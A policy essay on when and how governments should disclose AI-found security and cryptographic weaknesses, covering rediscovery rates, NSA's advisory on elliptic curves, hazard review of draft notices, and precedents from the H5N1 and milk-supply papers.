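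The process may also be too slow for the number of vulnerabilities AI now finds. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change because of a coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities. At Microsoft in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint alone, according to a ProPublica investigation by Dudley and Burke (2026) that Techdirt republished. A board of ten agencies could not debate bugs one by one at that rate for many months.

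### Heartbleed and EternalBlue

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption library, that let attackers read a server's memory, including its keys and users' passwords. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) recounts that the bug had gone unnoticed for years when Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it separately, within a few days of each other. In April 2014, Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this.

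If Bloomberg was right, NSA's silence left American banks and government offices exposed to anyone else who found the bug. Even if Bloomberg was wrong, the case counts against long secrecy. Two teams found the bug at nearly the same time after it had apparently gone unnoticed for years, so a flaw's long record of going unnoticed is weak evidence that it will stay that way.

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned the company. The Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The destructive NotPetya attack followed in June. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) cited both attacks as reminders that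 criminals can use the same flaws as the US government if nobody patches them.

Here someone stole NSA's secret, a risk that no estimate of rediscovery includes. Private notice gave Microsoft enough time to write a fix, but not everyone had installed it two months later. An administrator who read about the update in March could not have known that someone had stolen a working attack from NSA. A public warning that this update was unusually urgent might have protected some hospitals, but it would also have hinted at what NSA had lost.

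### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rediscovery is the independent discovery of a weakness that someone else already knows about. Keeping a weakness secret is safer when rediscovery is less likely, so researchers have tried to measure how likely it is.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined how many of about 200 zero-day flaws had become public. The data came from a private group, given the pseudonym BUSBY, that finds flaws and writes exploits. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance of an independent discovery was under 1% in the first 90 days and 5.7% in the first year. Over the whole life of the dataset, 40% of the flaws became public. A flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. Ablon and Bogart concluded that disclosure might protect people only modestly, although a severe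 enough flaw could justify it even if independent discovery was unlikely.

The dataset is small, and one group's flaws may be unusual. It also records when a flaw became public, not when an adversary found it. A foreign intelligence agency that finds a flaw will also keep it secret, so the true rate could be higher.

Herr, Schneier and Morris studied flaws reported to software makers and counted a rediscovery when two different parties had reported the same flaw. In July 2017 they announced that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year, about three times RAND's figure, as The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported. Herr told CyberScoop that if the rate was that high, the government should keep fewer flaws secret or examine its choices more aggressively.

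Many people still quote those figures, but Herr and colleagues have since lowered their own estimates. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) explains that they had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Google's automated testing had generated many of the duplicates, and others came from one person reporting the same bug twice. Herr and Schneier also withdrew an estimate of how many attacks came from flaws in NSA's stock, calling it a thought experiment at best. After checking the records by hand, Herr and colleagues published a revised version in October. Across more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, the rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The overall rate is still above the 1% to 9% in earlier research.

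The two studies' findings differ partly because they sampled different flaws. RAND's sample, from BUSBY, contained flaws that professionals had turned into working attacks. These may be harder to find than the flaws in an average bug report. RAND's sample is probably the closer match for a government that keeps a few very good attacks secret.

A small yearly chance adds up if the repair is slow. Let *r* be the chance that someone else finds the weakness in a given year, and *T* the number of years until people have repaired it. The chance that nobody finds it in one year is 1 − *r*. The chance that nobody finds it in *T* years is (1 − *r*)^*T*, so the chance that somebody does is

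1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*

Four years is a realistic repair time for encryption, since the UK wants its highest-priority systems finished by the end of 2030.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Found within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 13% | 24% | 42% |
| 20% | Top of their original range | 20% | 36% | 59% |
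| 50% | Invented, for comparison | 50% | 75% | 94% |

Even at RAND's rate, if a government stays silent through a four-year repair, there is about a one in five chance that someone else will find the same flaw in that time. These numbers are rough. The 12.7% is the share of flaws in the whole dataset that were reported a second time, so treating it as a yearly rate is a simplification. The formula also assumes a constant rate, but for Chrome and Android more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month after the original report. RAND's own figures fit that assumption badly, since at a steady 5.7% a year the average flaw would last about 17 years, and RAND's average is 6.9.

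The formula is still useful for comparing policies, because a warning can change both *T* and *r*. It shortens *T* by getting people to start the repair, and it may raise *r* by showing attackers where to look. At a yearly rate of 12.7%, cutting the repair from four years to three lowers the chance of rediscovery from 42% to 33%. By this measure, the warning is still worthwhile unless it raises the yearly rate above about 16.6%. A vague warning about "some cryptographic systems" might well stay under that limit, but one that named the mathematical trick would exceed it.

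### Why the old rates are probably too low

In both studies, people searched by hand or with the automatic tools of the time. In recent months, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography that had withstood years of expert scrutiny. The companies may have found different weaknesses, so this may not strictly be rediscovery, but two teams reaching the same kind of result within months is hard to reconcile with a rate of 5.7% a year.

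The PHP flaw is a clearer example, because Calif and Wiz found it independently before any public announcement. Criminals are also searching for flaws. Google's threat analysts confirmed that attackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day that bypassed two-factor authentication, the first documented case of its kind, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

There are good reasons to expect more overlap. Leading models are trained on much of the same material, so two of them may try the same ideas. Anyone with the money can run thousands of copies at once, and when a new model comes out, many people gain the same new ability in the same week.

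Some apparent discoveries are less impressive than they seem. Resilient Cyber also noted that one of Mythos's celebrated finds was a known flaw already in its training data, and that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, found its results on his code no more advanced than those of existing tools. Models have improved since then, but a single comparison can't establish a rate, and there seems to be no AI-era study on the scale of the 2017 ones. Until there is, an agency would be wise to use 20% a year as a cautious starting point for a flaw that current models can find, and to check whether its decision would change at 50%.

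AI could also shorten repair times by writing patches as well as finding bugs. So far, it has sometimes found bugs faster than engineers have fixed them. In a recording that ProPublica reviewed, a Microsoft manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to close the gap. But AI can't greatly speed up the replacement of equipment such as a hospital scanner.

### Restricting the research instead

A government can also try to keep *r* down by stopping people from looking for weaknesses. According to the Reuters report of 6 December, which relied on two anonymous sources, NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. It may also limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption, and demand to see any significant code-breaking result first. NSA has shown its proposals to AI companies. Reuters could not establish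 whether they would become formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

Some of the research has already stopped at NSA's request. Anthropic's work has been paused since October and Google's since November, and OpenAI has paused too. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the labs had told NSA they could plausibly break encryption.

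OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". A practical argument also supports his position. When a weakness takes years to repair, each further discovery is another secret that someone has to keep, and it may not change the advice. An organisation that is already replacing RSA as fast as it can gains little from learning of a second reason to do so.

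Soghoian thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are even roughly right, a halt in the US could delay discovery elsewhere by months at best, while the repair takes years.

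*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) draws on two historical cases. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which the government would have held spare keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside government, was free to examine it and found a serious vulnerability, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. Later, the Snowden documents revealed that NSA had secretly influenced Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating keys, and NIST withdrew it. Soghoian said that with NSA you never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". Dual_EC_DRBG is a reason to worry about the first-look proposal in particular, since NSA would learn of every new weakness before the people who could defend against it.

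The clearance rule would also affect people the companies need. The companies employ cryptographers from many countries, and one source told Reuters that some of them could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

Stopping commercial models from helping any customer attack widely used encryption seems sensible, and Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening safeguards for that purpose. Giving NSA a first look at findings could be useful if it had to pass each one to defenders by a fixed date, perhaps through an equities process that clearly covered mathematics. Without a deadline, the easiest course would be to say nothing. The case for a clearance rule is the weakest, because it would exclude many of the people best able to find weaknesses early and would not affect foreign laboratories.

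These limits do not repair anything. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), which considers AI-enabled discovery in both the US and China, calls for governments, software makers and operators of critical systems to coordinate their efforts. Restrictions might give them some time to do so, but the people who have to make the repairs still need to be told to start.

### A test for timing

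An agency that has decided to tell the public still has to choose when. Four questions cover most cases:

1. **Is a mitigation ready?** If people can do something useful today, the agency can publish today. If a patch is a week away, waiting a week usually costs little.
2. **How long will the repair take?** A patch that installs overnight can justify a short silence. A repair that takes years has to start before the danger is certain, so the agency should warn early and hold back the details.
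3. **Is anyone exploiting the weakness?** If so, secrecy mainly protects the attackers, and the agency should publish whatever helps victims, even without a patch.
4. **Is a leak likely?** The more people know, and the more easily others could find the weakness, the sooner the agency should have its advice ready.

When the answers conflict, the decision should usually depend on whether the capability is being exploited. The handling of EternalBlue in March 2017 narrowly failed this test. A patch was ready and a thief had the tool, and both were reasons to strongly urge people to install the update.

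Post-quantum methods could mitigate the problem in the December findings, the repair would take years, and officials reported no immediate and widespread threat. These facts favoured an early warning with few details. A leak was also likely because several companies and at least two governments had been informed. Soghoian reported that by 4 December the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda had inferred from NSA's guidance that the secret might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer, and that Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was broken. Neither account was official, but the agencies had withheld the details for about two days before people began trying to fill them in.

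## Finding what the text would give an attacker

Filippo Valsorda drew his inference about the December findings mainly from the list of encryption methods that NSA told operators to look for. An agency therefore has to check what an expert could infer from a draft as well as what it states. Possible inferences are harder to catch, because the clue may be an example someone chose or a name someone left out.

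A review could run like this:

1. Split the draft into separate items.
2. Label each item with the kind of hazard it carries.
3. Ask whether the item would save a capable attacker time, whether it is already public, and whether a defender needs it in order to act.
4. Keep the item, reword it, send it privately to those who need it, or cut it.
5. Compare what remains with the agency's earlier advice and with what others have published, and write down what an expert could infer.
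6. Give the draft to experts who do not know the finding and ask them to guess it.
7. If they guess correctly, redraft the notice or name the affected system outright.

### Sorting the explicit content

Each product name, version number, date, instruction and footnote counts as an item, as do the title, file name and links. For example, the web address of NSA's advisory includes the date 1 December, the day before its release. The date was harmless, but an algorithm's name there would have helped an attacker.

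Bostrom listed data, idea, attention, template, signalling and evocation hazards. Data hazards, such as attack code or the instructions that led an AI model to the flaw, are the easiest to spot because they look technical. An idea hazard can look like background information, and an attention hazard can be a single word, such as a product's name.

A template hazard arises when someone presents a pattern that others can copy. A step-by-step account of a real break-in helps defenders recognise the next one, but it also gives criminals a plan. A signalling hazard arises when people's actions reveal something about them. If an agency describes an intruder's tools in detail, the intruder may realise that the agency has been watching. An evocation hazard arises when the way something is presented can put readers in a harmful state of mind. A frightening headline makes people more likely to install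 a criminal's fake security update.

For the three questions in step 3, the reviewer should imagine a skilled attacker with a current AI model, since beginners mostly wait for other people's tools. "Already public" is a matter of degree, because an official notice confirms a rumour and can gather scattered facts in one place. To test whether a defender needs an item, the reviewer can delete it and ask whether an administrator would then do anything differently.

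The table applies the questions to an invented notice about a flaw that AI found in mail-server software. The agency plans to publish the notice on the day the fix comes out.

| Item in the draft | Hazard | Saves an attacker time? | Already public? | Does a defender need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product name and the version with the fix | Attention | A little | Yes, from the maker | Yes | Keep |
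| "An attacker needs no password" | Attention | A little | No | Yes, to decide what to patch first | Keep |
| Name of the faulty function | Data | Yes | The patch shows it | Only if they can switch it off | Cut, or say what to switch off |
| Instructions that led the AI to the flaw | Data | Yes, for other products too | No | No | Cut |
| The general mistake behind the flaw | Idea | Yes, for other products too | No | Makers of similar software do | Send to those makers |
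| Story of a real break-in | Template | Yes | No | They need the signs of an intruder | Keep the signs, cut the story |
| "We expect to issue another notice on Thursday" | Signalling | Yes, it suggests a second flaw | No | Perhaps, to keep staff on call | Tell critical operators privately |
| Headline: "Email is no longer safe" | Evocation | No | No | No | Rewrite |

The difficult items are those that are not yet public and would help both attackers and defenders. The agency can often tell defenders what to do without explaining why. For example, an administrator can install version 4.2 without knowing what was wrong with version 4.1.

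Some sensitive details look harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the exact dates of their cryptographic discoveries without explaining why, but the dates would help a rival laboratory estimate which generation of model it needed, and so how soon its own models might make the same discoveries.

### How a fix reveals the flaw

Anyone who has the old and new versions of a program can compare them to see what the maker changed, and in a security update many of those changes fix flaws. If the new version checks the length of a message and the old one did not, the old one probably mishandled messages that were too long. The maker can't hide the changes from attackers, because everyone who runs the program needs the patch.

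*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) showed that a computer could do some of this work. The researchers gave their system a program and its patched version, and it produced an exploit for the flaw that the patch repaired. It succeeded with five Microsoft programs, using patches from Windows Update. In many cases this took "minutes or less", according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in CGISecurity's *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation* (2008).

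Errata Security (2008), in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation*, objected that the system did not produce working exploits. The system automated only one of the many steps from a patch to a working attack, and only in certain cases. Hackers had already been studying patches by hand for some time.

AI agents can now attempt the other steps too. The agents that attacked MONAI Label found its flaw in minutes without a patch to guide them, and experts had exploits for the PHP flaws within days of the fix. Neither case shows how fast an AI model can work from a patch alone, but an agency would be unwise to count on more than a few hours between a fix and the first working attack.

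The name of the faulty function is worth cutting before the fix is released, because it would help an attacker find the flaw. After the release, a skilled attacker can find the name in the patch, especially if the software is open source, and the agency protects more people by getting them to install the update quickly than by withholding the name.

Early access to a fix carries the same risk. Brumley and colleagues warned that because Windows Update delivered patches in stages, an attacker who received one early could break into the many computers still waiting for it. A head start like the one in the PHP case can be worthwhile for hospitals and power companies, but anyone who receives the fix early can use it to find the flaw, which is a reason to keep the head start short.

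Temporary mitigations can be just as revealing. If an agency tells people to turn off image previews, attackers will look for a flaw in image previews. A filter that blocks malicious traffic has to describe that traffic. Sometimes a cloud or hosting company can apply the filter for all its customers without publishing it. Otherwise the agency can recommend a broader measure, such as turning off all previews, and accept that people will lose some features they could safely have kept.

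When the weakness is in the mathematics of encryption, a list of methods to stop using can reveal as much as a patch.

### What outsiders read into NSA's list

NIST has standardised the elliptic curves P-256, P-384 and P-521, where the number is the curve's size in bits. Curve25519 is a popular alternative of about the same size as P-256. Programs use it in X25519 to agree on keys and in Ed25519 to sign messages. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, far too many for anyone to carry out, and cryptographers call this 128 bits of security.

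In the advisory, NSA told operators to record the algorithms in each system and to check particularly for any not approved in either CNSA 2.0 or CNSA 1.0, its 2015 list. Its examples were DSA, an old signature method; every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521; EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519; outdated settings for Diffie-Hellman, an older way of agreeing on keys; and pairing-based cryptography, which relies on special curves. NSA did not mention P-256 by name, and it left RSA out of the examples.

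Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* the same day. He concluded that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Curve25519, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". NSA had flagged both curves but not RSA. For root certificates, which vouch for all the others in a network, the agency accepted P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, and even 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems. Most pairing-based cryptography also depends on groups of about 256 bits, so it fitted the pattern.

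Valsorda also noticed that NSA now allowed hybrids, which it had previously recommended against. A hybrid combines a post-quantum method with an older one, so an attacker has to break both. He took the change as a sign of hurry, since a hybrid that uses X25519 is the most widely available way to get post-quantum protection. He inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because NSA had reported no advance in quantum hardware, and without one a better quantum algorithm would not yet threaten anybody.

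The list supports his conclusion less well than it first seems to, because a list of everything NSA has not approved would look much the same. NSA flagged all but two curves, and some of the flagged ones, such as Curve448, are larger than P-384. It also flagged old methods that use no curves.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on cryptography, had found the advice puzzling. In *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), he wrote that cryptographers have had less time to study the post-quantum methods, so he would have expected AI to do more damage to them. To him, NSA's list seemed to explain the advice, because it implied a break of elliptic curves.

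Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that he thought an AI system had found an attack just about good enough to threaten some curves, while larger ones remained safe. He was more surprised that NSA still accepted RSA, which suggested to him that AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers, or perhaps that someone had proved the problem to be hard. He also warned ordinary readers against adopting NSA's concerns, since NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more. Bellovin and Schneier both drew on Valsorda's post, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent analyses would be.

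Ryan Hurst trusts Valsorda's judgement but was not convinced. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) noted that NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected both in the advisory with or without a new attack. He thought a simpler explanation for the urgency was that AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly it replaces anything. His example of this slowness was DNSSEC, a system for authenticating internet addresses. Federal agencies had to adopt it by December 2009, but nearly seventeen years later NIST can still find federal domains without it.

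Others supported Hurst's reading of the list. Matthew Garrett, a security developer, explained in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family. Leaving out Ed25519 therefore doesn't imply that it is insecure, though he found something in the wording slightly odd. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi made a similar point, summarised in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), that NSA dropped P-256 from its approved suite a decade ago, so its absence now is weak evidence of a new break.

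The same history can also support a more sinister theory. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) notes that CNSA 1.0 required 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA. Wang suspects that NSA already knew of a weakness in the smaller curves. This is speculation, and similar theories have circulated for years. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, by Koblitz and Menezes, examines theories about elliptic curves that arose after NSA's 2015 statement on post-quantum cryptography, because people found its wording and timing peculiar. Wang was still using that statement as evidence eleven years later. A reviewer has to assume that readers will compare a new notice with everything the agency has published.

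Schneier later added to his post that a "reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken. He did not know the details, and he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They may call a method broken when an attack needs fewer steps than the method's designers promised, even if nobody could carry out the attack. Suppose an attack on P-256 took 2^100 steps rather than 2^128. That would count as a break, but not an emergency, because a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. int08h joked that AI had reduced 2^128 to 2^64. The same machine would finish that many steps in about 18 seconds, so that break would be an emergency.

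These interpretations spread quickly. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026), published on a general technology site, reported Valsorda's conclusion about 17 hours after he published it, along with the Cloudflare chief executive's advice to assume that RSA was also affected. Officials have confirmed very little of this. As of 6 December, neither the government nor the companies had identified the affected standards or explained how badly the findings damaged them, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026).

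| Claim | Who made it | Have the government or the companies confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use | NSA and the companies | Yes |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | The companies | Yes |
| 256-bit elliptic curves are much weaker than experts thought | Valsorda | No |
| P-256 is broken, in the cryptographers' sense | Schneier's unnamed source | No |
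| AI has made no progress against RSA | Bellovin, as an inference | No |
| The attack needs no quantum computer | Valsorda, as an inference | No |
| NSA has known of the weakness since 2015 | Wang, as a suspicion | No |

### Estimating how much the wording reveals

Valsorda and Hurst disagreed about how surprising NSA's list would have been without a new attack on small curves. A reviewer can answer that question with a rough probability.

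Suppose an attacker considers three possibilities. The weakness affects only 256-bit curves, or all elliptic curves, or RSA as well as the curves. The attacker begins by thinking each equally likely, then estimates how likely NSA would have been to write this list in each case. The updated probability of a possibility *H* is

P(*H* | wording) = P(*H*) × P(wording | *H*) ÷ the sum of the same product for all three possibilities

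With equal starting chances, the calculation reduces to dividing each likelihood by the total. The likelihoods below are invented.

| What the weakness affects | Starting chance | Likelihood, if NSA wrote the list for this finding | Updated chance | Likelihood, if NSA mostly repeated standing policy | Updated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit curves only | 33% | 0.8 | 76% | 0.8 | 42% |
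| All elliptic curves | 33% | 0.2 | 19% | 0.6 | 32% |
| RSA as well | 33% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.5 | 26% |

If NSA wrote the list for this finding, it is unlikely to have recommended RSA or P-384 if it knew they were weak. The probability of the first possibility therefore rises to 0.8 ÷ 1.05, or 76%, and an attacker with limited time and computing power would know where to start. If NSA mostly repeated its standing policy, it might have written the same words in any of the three cases. The probability then rises only to 0.8 ÷ 1.9, or 42%, which gives the attacker little guidance.

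The truth is probably between the two. Even an agency repeating old policy would be reluctant to recommend a method it knew was weak to its own operators. Likelihoods of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 give a probability of 57%.

The exercise also separates clues that something serious was found from clues about which method is weak. NSA's new tolerance of hybrids suggests that it was in a hurry, which makes a serious finding more likely. But NSA would probably have hurried whichever of the three methods were weak, so the clue doesn't point to any one of them. A reviewer should worry most about wording that would be strange unless the secret were true.

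An attacker can also combine small clues from different publishers. On 3 December Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the Chrome browser would stop trusting P-256 keys from certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity. Suppose that after reading NSA's list the attacker saw only a 42% chance that 256-bit curves alone are weak, and thought Google's announcement 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 likely in the three cases. The announcement would then raise that chance to 74%.

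That figure may be too high, because Google referred readers to NSA's advisory for suitable replacements. If Google was only following NSA, the attacker has counted the same clue twice. But if Google was acting on a private briefing, its announcement deserves more weight. Outsiders can't tell which, so an agency that briefs companies privately should review both its own text and what those companies plan to publish.

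The calculation is useful for comparing two drafts, even though it leaves out possibilities the attacker has not thought of and nobody can measure the likelihoods precisely. If one draft would move an informed reader to 76% and the other to 42%, and both would lead operators to do the same work, the agency should publish the second.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to hide a finding is to give advice that covers more than the finding. According to a report in *The Information* quoted by int08h, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in late November not to use the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. The fields he listed included factoring (which RSA depends on), discrete logarithms (elliptic curves) and lattice problems (the main post-quantum methods), so an outsider could not tell from the list which one worried him.

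Broad advice wastes effort and can delay the most important repairs. Suppose only 256-bit curves are weak, and an organisation has 1,000 certificates and connections, 400 of which use them. Its staff can replace ten a week. If they know which curves are weak, they can replace those 400 in 40 weeks, and the average weak item waits about 20 weeks. If they replace all 1,000 in no particular order, the job takes 100 weeks and the average weak item waits about 50.

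Most of the extra work in December would have been needed eventually, because the threat from quantum computers means that organisations have to replace RSA anyway. But if the flaw were in one mail program, advice to replace all mail software would be absurd, because most of that work would never be needed. An agency can reduce the delay by using public reasons to set the order of work. It can tell people to start with data that must stay secret for decades and equipment that is hard to update, neither of which points to a particular algorithm.

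An agency can also include its advice in an existing programme, as Britain's NCSC did with its 2025 timetable. The NCSC named no algorithms to drop, so readers could infer much less from its advice than from NSA's list. NSA could have revealed less by giving no examples and telling operators to check for anything outside its approved lists, though operators would have had to look up a little more. Experts could still have noticed that the lists omit P-256, but they have omitted it since 2015.

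The drawback is that people may not notice anything has changed. A manager who sees the same deadline as before may reasonably leave the work until next year. The method also needs an existing programme that fits, and there was none for PHP. Later changes to the programme can also reveal the secret. If NIST's new timetable retires P-256 two years before RSA, readers will conclude that P-256 is the one at risk.

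Before publishing a draft, the agency could test how much it gives away by showing it to a few outside experts who don't know the finding. Each would write down what they think the finding is and how sure they are. People who already know it are poor judges because they can't read the text as a stranger would. A second group could read only the agency's standing advice. If both groups make the same guesses with the same confidence, the new wording gives away little.

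Valsorda published his post within hours of the advisory and described it as hastily drafted, so an afternoon's test might have caught the problem. The test would still take time, and the agency may have little. Each test reader would also learn that a warning was coming, and a good one might guess the secret and have to keep it. Five readers also can't match the thousands who will study the published notice with help from AI models. So although a correct guess is strong evidence that the text gives the secret away, a wrong guess is only mildly reassuring.

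The remaining choice is to name the affected system outright. Google showed with Chrome how useful this can be. It told website operators to check whether any certificate in their chain comes from an authority with a P-256 key and, if so, to replace it by 15 March, when Chrome will start showing visitors a full-page warning. An operator can do that without understanding elliptic curves. Google said only that it was responding to "increased urgency", not that P-256 was broken. But site owners have only 102 days to get new certificates, and some may find that a supplier or an old device can't handle the replacement.

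For an agency, the attention hazard is the larger risk, because an official statement would carry far more weight than Valsorda's inference. A foreign intelligence agency might hesitate to spend a year of computing time on the basis of a blogger's reading of a list, but it would hesitate less if the information came from NSA.

Staying vague also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described how even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat. By Saturday the administration and the two companies were issuing coordinated reassurances, and a US official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food. According to Johnson, people online had begun to fear that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

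A hint is often the worst of these options, because experts can decode it and everyone else only becomes anxious. An agency that wants to keep the name secret should publish advice it might have published anyway. If test readers still guess the name, and operators would work faster knowing it, the agency should usually publish it. In December the case for naming was weaker than the confusion suggested, because Hurst and Valsorda disagreed about the curves but agreed on what to do next, so organisations could start work without knowing who was right.

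Officials then have to stick to the decision when reporters call. If a spokesperson says on Monday that RSA is safe and on Tuesday declines to discuss P-256, the refusal will sound like confirmation that P-256 is unsafe. Ollie Whitehouse avoided this in December by naming no algorithm.

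## What biosecurity disputes show about withholding details

Biosecurity is the effort to keep dangerous organisms, and the knowledge needed to make them, away from people who would misuse them. Biologists were arguing about what to leave out of publications long before AI could find flaws in encryption. In 2005 US health officials asked a journal to hold back a paper on the milk supply, and in 2011 an advisory board asked two teams of flu researchers to publish their results without the methods. The details came out in both cases.

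### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that seldom infects people but often kills those it does infect. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 confirmed human cases between 2003 and 2018, of which 454 were fatal. In 2011 the virus did not pass reliably from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September and sent his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

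The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. In December it recommended withholding key details, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. MDedge reported that the board objected to the methods sections. It wanted the public to know that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, but wanted to restrict the details of how to a few people.

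The plan depended on getting the full papers to those few. Health officials who track the virus in birds could use the list of mutations, and many of them worked in countries where H5N1 was common. But no secure system existed for sending them the list, and setting one up raised hard questions, many of them legal. Someone would have had to decide who in each country had a legitimate need, then trust all those people to keep the list secret.

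In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments of this kind, but it lasted about a year. By the time most of the work resumed, funders had new rules for vetting proposals.

In February the World Health Organization brought the researchers and officials together. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data, clarified their findings and rewrote their papers. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, in closed session with a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some corrections. The US health secretary agreed on 20 April.

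NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the rewritten papers would not let anyone cause harm in the near term, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. They feared that if the details were withheld, other countries would see the US as hiding useful health information and would share less of their own.

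The six dissenters drew the opposite conclusion from Fouchier's data. His viruses seemed to them about as lethal as the natural strain, so they thought the paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted its benefits. The virus might evolve differently in nature, officials looking for the laboratory mutations might miss more important ones, and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain before it had spread widely.

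The March vote can fairly be called a reversal, but the board was voting on different manuscripts and had more information. It also kept one limit, a ban on publishing anything that would let a reader build a virus both highly lethal and airborne. The episode therefore doesn't prove that the first request was wrong, but it does show that redaction is a poor option when the people who need the missing pages have no way to get them.

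Eighteen experts had the same papers and the same briefing, yet they disagreed about the factual question of what the viruses could do. An agency reviewing its own draft should expect its reviewers to disagree about the hardest items too, and should record the dissent in case the minority turns out to be right.

The board had also acted late, since Fouchier had already spoken in Malta. Its request to withhold details alerted people around the world to the two papers. Lewis and colleagues see this danger in any public fight over whether to release something.

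### The milk supply paper

In 2005 Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, modelled a terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) planned to publish their paper on 25 May, according to BioEd Online. Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry* reported that Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the health department, wrote to the academy calling the paper a "road map for terrorists". He objected to its detail on weak points in the supply chain and on quantities.

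PNAS waited four weeks, then published the paper "as originally accepted", according to The Scientist. The department still disagreed. Its spokesman said the department, not the academy, would have to deal with any dire consequences, HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* reported. That complaint is reasonable, and it applies to anyone who publishes a hazard that others must manage.

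Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, answered in an editorial that there was "everything to be gained by alerting the public and state governments", who could help the federal government in its effort to get every milk processor to adopt pasteurisation methods that would protect the supply. The new methods would add about one cent to the price of a half-gallon, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2005).

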